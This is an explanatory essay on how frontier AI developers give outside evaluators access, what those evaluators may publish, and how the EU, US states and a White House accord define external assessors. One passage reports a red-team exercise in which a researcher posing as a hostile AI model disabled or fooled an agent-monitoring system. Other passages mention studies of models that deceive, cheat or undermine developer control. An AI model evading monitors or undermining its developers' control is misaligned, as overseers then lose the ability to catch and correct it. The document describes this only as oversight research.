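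In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. METR relied on private documents from Anthropic, so depending on a company for access doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticising it. But METR criticised only the argument, which is less damaging than finding that the risk was high.

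METR had been more favorable in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. It considered the evidence reasonably complete and the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). That judgment is more useful than Anthropic's own assurance about the redactions, because METR had seen the redacted material.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic had tried something similar on a small scale earlier that year, when a METR researcher spent three weeks there playing the part of a hostile AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also checked the researcher's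 notes, as they might check a model's reasoning. An evaluator who could only question a model through an ordinary connection could not have learned this.

When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, it said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants evaluators to see this material and then give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a good reason to embed evaluators, though the public has to rely on their account of documents it can't see.

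Amodei compared the plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. The objection about authority is right, since a bank can't remove its supervisor over a harsh report. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic gave METR access that it could have refused, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which one would not expect if the company were trying to hide.

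OpenAI's version has more detailed public terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with staff. OpenAI also set rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication timing.

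The main difference from employee-level access is that an assessor's access varies "depending on what each assessment needs." An employee might come across a problem nobody had thought to ask about, while an assessor with access to one training run can't easily discover that the trouble is in another.

METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also plan to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay in which Transluce staff will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

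Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems right, since its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which anyone relying on Goodfire's conclusions would want to know.

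Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest account of what an assessor may say. It describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI to examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. Apollo plans two public reports.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

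The rule about employees has a reasonable purpose, because staff can be wrong or repeat gossip. But it works worst when an employee's account is the only evidence of something important. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI would decide whether the public could read about it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the account, readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something.

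Apollo calls its right to describe these limits "meta-transparency", and it may already be proving useful. On December 4, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users. Under an agreement like METR's for GPT-4, Apollo would have had no right to say this. The right lets Apollo warn readers about a gap in the evidence, though Apollo can't make OpenAI fill it.

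| Arrangement | What the company could remove or block | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | The whole publication | Nothing without approval, because the contract terms were confidential |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Its own private information, or its whole participation | Which redactions mattered, but not that a company had left |
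| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff | How the limits affected its conclusions |

### Evaluators with secrets of their own

Evaluators sometimes need to keep their test questions private from the developer. Sending the questions to a model through the developer's systems usually reveals them to the developer. If they later end up in training data, the next model may memorize the answers, and its score will then be a poor measure of its ability.

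Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as one reason why OpenAI's o3 took only the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The organisers did not give it their fully hidden questions. Questions about hacking or weapons may also be too dangerous to share, and a developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers can train a model to score well without making it safer.

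Bucknall and colleagues say that a model's owner and an evaluator have a mutual privacy problem when each needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need details of the model's design, and the owner may want to see the questions to check that the test is fair.

The evaluator also needs to know that it is testing the same model the developer sells, since a developer could in principle supply a cautious version for the test and sell a less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This would help only if the evaluator could verify that the developer was using the identifiers honestly.

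AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was meant to protect both sides. Google and AVERI first agreed on the program that would run. Google could keep some of its code hidden, but the hidden parts were supposed to use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. The computer's hardware then produced a signed statement of which program was running. After both sides approved it, the encrypted questions and the encrypted model went into a sealed part of the machine. The model answered there, and only AVERI could decrypt the results.

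The pilot fell short of this design. MINT Research reports that some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in time, so AVERI agreed to a set-up in which nobody could inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce Google's operating system from its source. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent.

The method added less than 5% to the computing work. Legal and code review took far more effort. The tested model was small enough to run on a single chip, and the organisers haven't yet shown that the method works for the largest models. Singapore's AI safety institute used the same approach to test Gemini with its own private questions, which suggests that other evaluators could adopt it.

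The technique solves one problem of independence, because Google couldn't prepare the model for questions it had never seen. But the technique doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish its findings.

### Researchers without an invitation

Uninvited researchers avoid most of these negotiations. They test the public product, usually through an ordinary account, and haven't agreed to show the developer a draft. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic set conditions for outside hacking tests, but these don't apply to customers using a model with its safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5.

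Researchers may break a company's terms of use by trying to get past its safeguards, which is often the point of the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who probe models this way risk losing access or facing legal threats. A researcher may therefore drop a project or keep quiet about a flaw, even if no company has complained.

Some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't take action against people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. To be useful, the promise would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a company can quickly stop a researcher's work by closing their account, without going to court.

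A criminal looking for a jailbreak can behave much like a researcher looking for one. Companies could reasonably ask researchers to register, or to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing. But they shouldn't be able to choose only friendly applicants, because the researchers who most need protection are those the company would rather not hear from. Someone outside the company could decide who qualifies.

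A safe harbour also wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or private documents. Of all evaluators, uninvited researchers have the most freedom over what they publish, but they can usually find a problem only after the public has been exposed to it.

### Who has the means to test?

Access and freedom to publish are of little use to an evaluator without computers, money or staff. To address this, Adan and colleagues propose a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into authority over design (what to test and how) and authority over infrastructure (the computers, data, funding and models).

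One study used public documents to examine twelve projects evaluating AI in Africa between 2022 and 2025. Researchers who designed a project but didn't control its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. In many projects, African contributors supplied data, language skills and test questions, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the rest.

Adan and colleagues found a similar division in three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In 2025 Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and impersonation, translated test material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the results. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and no public record shows that Kenya ran a model. Kenya's researchers were credited as co-authors, but that doesn't mean they could have repeated the test on their own.

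The evidence covers only twelve projects, which the researchers selected from more than 200 candidates, and relies on what the organisers wrote down. Two of the projects reviewed other people's work and didn't need to run models. An institute may also have had equipment that isn't mentioned in the documents. Still, the finding is plausible, because whoever supplies the computers can stop supplying them.

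The framework also addresses the dispute over whether free model credits compromise an evaluator. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the money lasts, but credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. On this view, METR's credits matter less as income than as something else a developer can take away. The distinction slightly understates donors' power, since they can decline to renew a grant.

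### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions. The best evidence on this comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026. The centre's researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

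The researchers then identified 211 findings about particular models or developers that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they searched for a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have publicly described the response and linked it to the finding.

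They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments did a little more with the results, or at least left more evidence of doing so. The researchers documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings counted as having no response. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, because a description could help attackers, or announce a fix without saying who found the problem. Both would count as no response. Some findings may have concerned models that the company was about to replace. The researchers had to judge for themselves whether a response was proportionate, and they couldn't include findings that companies had kept confidential.

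The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted. This is a problem even if most companies behave well, because a careless company and a careful but secretive one look the same. It also weakens the case for an evaluator accepting limits on publication in return for private influence over the company. That trade might be reasonable if the company then fixed the problems the evaluator found, but the public has little evidence that companies do this.

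Stephen Casper co-wrote both the study and Charnock and colleagues' paper, and both recommend giving outsiders a stronger position. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and fix the problems, and for someone to check the fixes afterwards. OpenAI's repair of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have been a good candidate for such a check.

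## Whom do laws and official agreements accept as an external assessor?

Developers usually don't have to justify calling a tester independent. This has begun to change, because several governments now require or encourage outside assessment and have had to decide who may do it. The European Union has written the fullest definition of an external assessor, while the agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't define one.

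### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, describes one way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. A developer can decline to sign it and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

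A developer that signs agrees to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model, in addition to its own staff. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. They must also reach their conclusions free of the developer's control, and contract terms and a conflict-of-interest policy must protect that freedom. Anthropic's definition of October 2026 is similar but also rules out holding equity in the developer.

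The code forbids dependence but not payment. An evaluator that earned 2% of its income from one developer would probably qualify, and one that earned 60% surely wouldn't, but the code sets no threshold. It's also unclear what counts as operational dependence. METR, for example, couldn't do much of its work without access to developers' unreleased models. A strict reading would exclude almost everyone who tests such models, so the term is presumably meant more narrowly.

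Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, secure ways of handling information, and a willingness to protect any commercial secrets they have to see. Under the code, a doctorate, three years of relevant work, or a widely used test designed by someone on the team can each count as evidence of any testing team's expertise.

The developer chooses the evaluator. Depending on the risk, the developer may have to share the model's reasoning and internal activity, the version with the fewest safeguards, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. It should usually give the evaluator at least 20 business days, and it must provide enough computing power for long runs and repeats.

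The duty to provide computing power is relevant to the dispute over free model credits. A signatory that charged METR to run its model at length could be breaking the code, so the developer owes credits for that purpose.

Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's test questions, or the model's answers, without permission. AVERI and Google needed special hardware to guarantee something similar.

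The rules on external evaluators are weakest on publication, because they don't give evaluators a right to publish. The developer sends a report, with a section for external reports, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies must publish summaries of their reports. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from the explanatory website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adds the condition that they should do so "when needed to reduce risks". The developer will usually be the first to judge whether that need exists.

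### When a developer can go without an outsider

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the code in July 2025. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight tests, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk.

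The exception makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is riskier when a developer has changed its training methods, since two models with the same scores can differ in how readily they deceive people. The exception requires only that there is no *known* difference, but outside evaluators are useful largely because they find unknown ones, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. The developer also makes the comparison itself, although it must allow a margin for uncertainty.

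The code also exempts a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. There are few evaluators, so a search made in good faith could fail. But the developer sets the terms of the job. If good evaluators turned the job down because of a sweeping confidentiality clause, the developer might argue that they weren't qualified, since the code requires qualified evaluators to protect commercial secrets.

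The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial and management independence, which would supply some of the missing detail, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report from October 2026. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July. The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some may later be scored under the system they discussed. Evaluators had a similar interest in the outcome when they wrote AEF-1, but here a regulator makes the final decision.

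The scores will apply to evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) stated that the workshop would not cover experts whom the Commission appoints. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, and these experts would not need to please the developer to get their next job. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

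### What the American states require

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The Act requires large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year from 2028. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that the Act also sets requirements for access, retention and publication of the audit results.

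Under the EU code, the external evaluator tests a model. In Illinois, developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it each year, so an auditor can check the company against its written commitments. This is closer to an ordinary audit, but because the company writes its own framework, a developer with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

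Because the law places the duty on developers, they will presumably hire their own auditors. Much then depends on what "independent" means. If it means only legal separation, a testing vendor with a large contract from the same developer might qualify.

California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI developers follow safety rules. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, these laws regulate who may audit but don't require developers to hire anyone.

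Who the register covers will depend largely on what counts as an AI audit. METR, which is based in California, has said that its early work for OpenAI and Anthropic should not be called auditing. A narrow definition would leave out most of today's evaluators, while a very broad one might include academics who test a public model without an invitation and would be least able to handle the paperwork.

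Virginia hasn't yet set any rules for auditors. HB 797 requires a state commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition, which supports these laws, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books. It argues that the system works because a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after Enron. But Andersen collapsed after the fraud had come to light, which was too late for Enron's shareholders. The group also cites Apple's and IBM's quarterly results as examples of what auditors vouch for, but auditors normally only review quarterly figures, a lighter check than the full annual audit. AI laws could cause the same confusion if they call every kind of check an audit.

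### What Congress is considering

No federal law defines an AI auditor. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, put "Independent Verification" in the same subtitle as transparency and whistleblower protection. By December, three other proposals were prominent, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026).

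| Proposal | Who would do the checking | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations under the new regulator, without binding federal safety standards | When it judged the model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Evaluations under the new regulator | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | When it judged the model dangerous |
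| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would work for the government, unlike those now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company couldn't end the arrangement because it disliked a report. But politicians could pressure the evaluators, as they may have pressured CAISSI's staff. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

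One argument for Anthropic's approach is that there are few good evaluators, and a slow licensing system could keep some of them waiting while new models came out. But licensing lets a regulator reject evaluators that are incompetent or too close to their clients. Without it, either the developer screens evaluators or nobody does. Anthropic also has a direct interest in whether evaluators need licences, because it already works with some that a licensing body might reject.

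The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change. The three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws alone. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, so the draft could override it before anyone has used it.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules that includes third-party audits. A commentary on it, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is a sequence "with unstated prerequisites", and that the audits are among the parts that depend on them. Audits in most of these texts also depend on unstated prerequisites, since someone has to write a standard before an auditor can check a company against it.

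### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the document as two pages long, including a signature page.

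webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, follows the wording closely. Each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
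3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't define "auditor", "evaluator" or "independence". It doesn't specify who pays, what the external assessor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. Under the fourth layer, the reports go to the board committee.

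The accord only requires the outside assessor to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company's one monitor was designed to catch only a tenth of dangerous behaviour and did so, an auditor who kept to the accord's wording could give it a clean report. Illinois has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a company there must at least publish the framework it will be held to.

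The accord has no enforcement mechanism. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is roughly what the third layer requires an outsider to do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". The accord is at least public, whereas *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) had reported in August that the government was not publishing an earlier voluntary framework.

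In December the companies agreed to deadlines after meeting the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the six companies. SpaceX has since replaced xAI among them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
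| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditor thus arrives a month before the minimum standards. That could be useful if the companies let the auditor comment on the standards, but it would then be checking rules it had helped write. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

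The wording changed between September and December. In September, the companies were to "partner with" an outsider. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying they will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The newer phrase omits "independent" and "or evaluator", and "hire" suggests a fee. Read literally, the September wording would have covered METR's unpaid work for Anthropic, but the newer wording might not. The White House was probably just summarising and didn't intend this change, but the companies have four weeks to choose an auditor and only these phrases to guide them.

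### The texts side by side

| Text | Who qualifies | Who selects and pays | Conflicts barred | Access owed | What is published | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Qualified evaluators independent of the developer | Developer selects and supplies resources | Financial, operational or management dependence | Model, documents and computing power, usually for 20 business days or more | Summaries of the developer's report, when needed | Developer must show compliance with the AI Act another way, or risk a fine |
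| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | Presumably the developer | Depends on the meaning of "independent" | The Act has requirements on access | The Act has requirements on publication | A breach of state law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Whoever wants an audit | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on the same standards | Depends on the same standards | Unregistered auditors may not offer audits |
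| White House accord | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", undefined | The company | None specified | None specified | Nothing required | No penalty |

The same firm could count as an independent assessor under the White House accord but not under the EU code. Four of the accord's signatories are Irregular's customers, and any of them could name it as their auditor, even though it builds some of their test environments. Under the EU code, Irregular's eligibility would depend on how much of its income came from the developer it was assessing. In California, it would depend on standards that the working groups haven't written. METR would easily meet the accord's September wording and would have a strong case under the EU code.

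### How the headlines described the accord

Most of the September headlines didn't mention auditors. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) described only the event, as did *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter that called the commitments voluntary. These headlines were accurate and gave readers no reason to expect an independent inspector.

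Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) went further, ending its headline with "Audits And Board Oversight". This is defensible because the accord uses the word "audits", but a reader would probably imagine something like a financial audit, which follows a set standard and produces a report. The summary of Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) was fairer because it mentioned "independent audits" and "voluntary commitments" together, and "promises" was a good choice of word for the headline.

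The clearest error was in the line under the headline of Duball's article, which said that the pact included "independent auditing standards". The pact contains no auditing standards, and audit firms later complained about their absence. The body of the article was more accurate and reported that nobody had announced a way of enforcing the commitments.

ANI described a voluntary pledge in legal language, saying that companies "must" do things the document "mandates". Its story explained only near the end that the pledge was self-regulation. Three of the headlines used the phrase "morally binding", always in quotation marks. The quotation marks help, but a hurried reader may remember only the word "binding".

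By contrast, Basu (2026) summarized the terms in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This captures the lack of enforcement better than any of the other descriptions, but it omits the one layer that involves an outside party.

In December, headlines began using the word "auditor". The Jerusalem Post's headline suggests that the task force imposed a deadline, but the companies had agreed to it. Stan's article had two headlines. The one on the page said that AI labs "agree to hire external safety auditors". The one shown when the article is shared attributed the news to the White House and put "monitor model safety" in quotation marks. The second is better because it shows whose description it is.

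Unlike the coverage of Irregular, these stories lend some support to the claim that the press treats commercial firms as outside auditors. Reporters took the word "auditors" from the White House and were using it for firms before the deadline for choosing auditors. If a company announces that it has hired a testing vendor to meet the deadline, the press will already have a practice of calling such firms auditors.

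### Should auditors need accreditation?

Audit firms quickly noticed the missing definitions. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argued that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. An audit firm might accept a narrow task, find nothing wrong and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a judgement of the whole system. It might even have helped design the controls it was checking.

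Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent checks on the quality of audits. A recognised body would also accredit assessors "where appropriate", confirming that they are competent and impartial.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar case three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose headline continues "The White House Accord needs rules for people like me." According to the article's summary, a credible market protects the public and keeps auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't."

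Both firms sell audits, and Fortune disclosed that Schellman sells the accredited services that Desai's article discusses. Accreditation would probably help firms that already have it and understand the process, at the expense of small research groups. The two firms' commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the details of their proposals, but the argument about undercutting is sound, and the pollution audits in Gujarat support it.

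But accreditation also has limits. Arthur Andersen was fully licensed when it audited Enron. A certificate can show that an auditor is competent and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it doesn't stop a client from replacing the auditor after a harsh report.

The better objection to accrediting assessors is that nobody yet knows quite what to accredit them in. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design tests that measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. If a government fixed the approved methods now, auditors might spend years running outdated tests because the rules required them. METR's large revision of its estimate for GPT-5.4 shows that even the leading methods are unsettled.

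Strict entry rules could also exclude people whose skills are needed. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators understand how models behave, that assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to judge everything. An accreditation scheme designed by accountants might keep out the researchers who know how to catch a model cheating. As an example of progress, Desai cites AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, which now offer a standard examination of a firm's security controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

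The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle, but its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A certificate could have that last effect if a company could escape blame for an accident by showing it to a court.

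The centre's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. It appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The White House accord could have the same problem, because an auditor who checks only whether controls work as intended may never ask whether the company needs better ones.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Methods for testing models are immature, so rules about them should be easy to change. The EU code handles this reasonably well by accepting several kinds of expertise and leaving the AI Office to revise its scoring. Conflicts of interest are much better understood. A government can require auditors to disclose what a developer pays them, or bar them from auditing controls they designed, before it knows how to detect a deceptive model. The six companies could adopt both rules in the contracts they sign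 by December 31, without waiting for accreditation.
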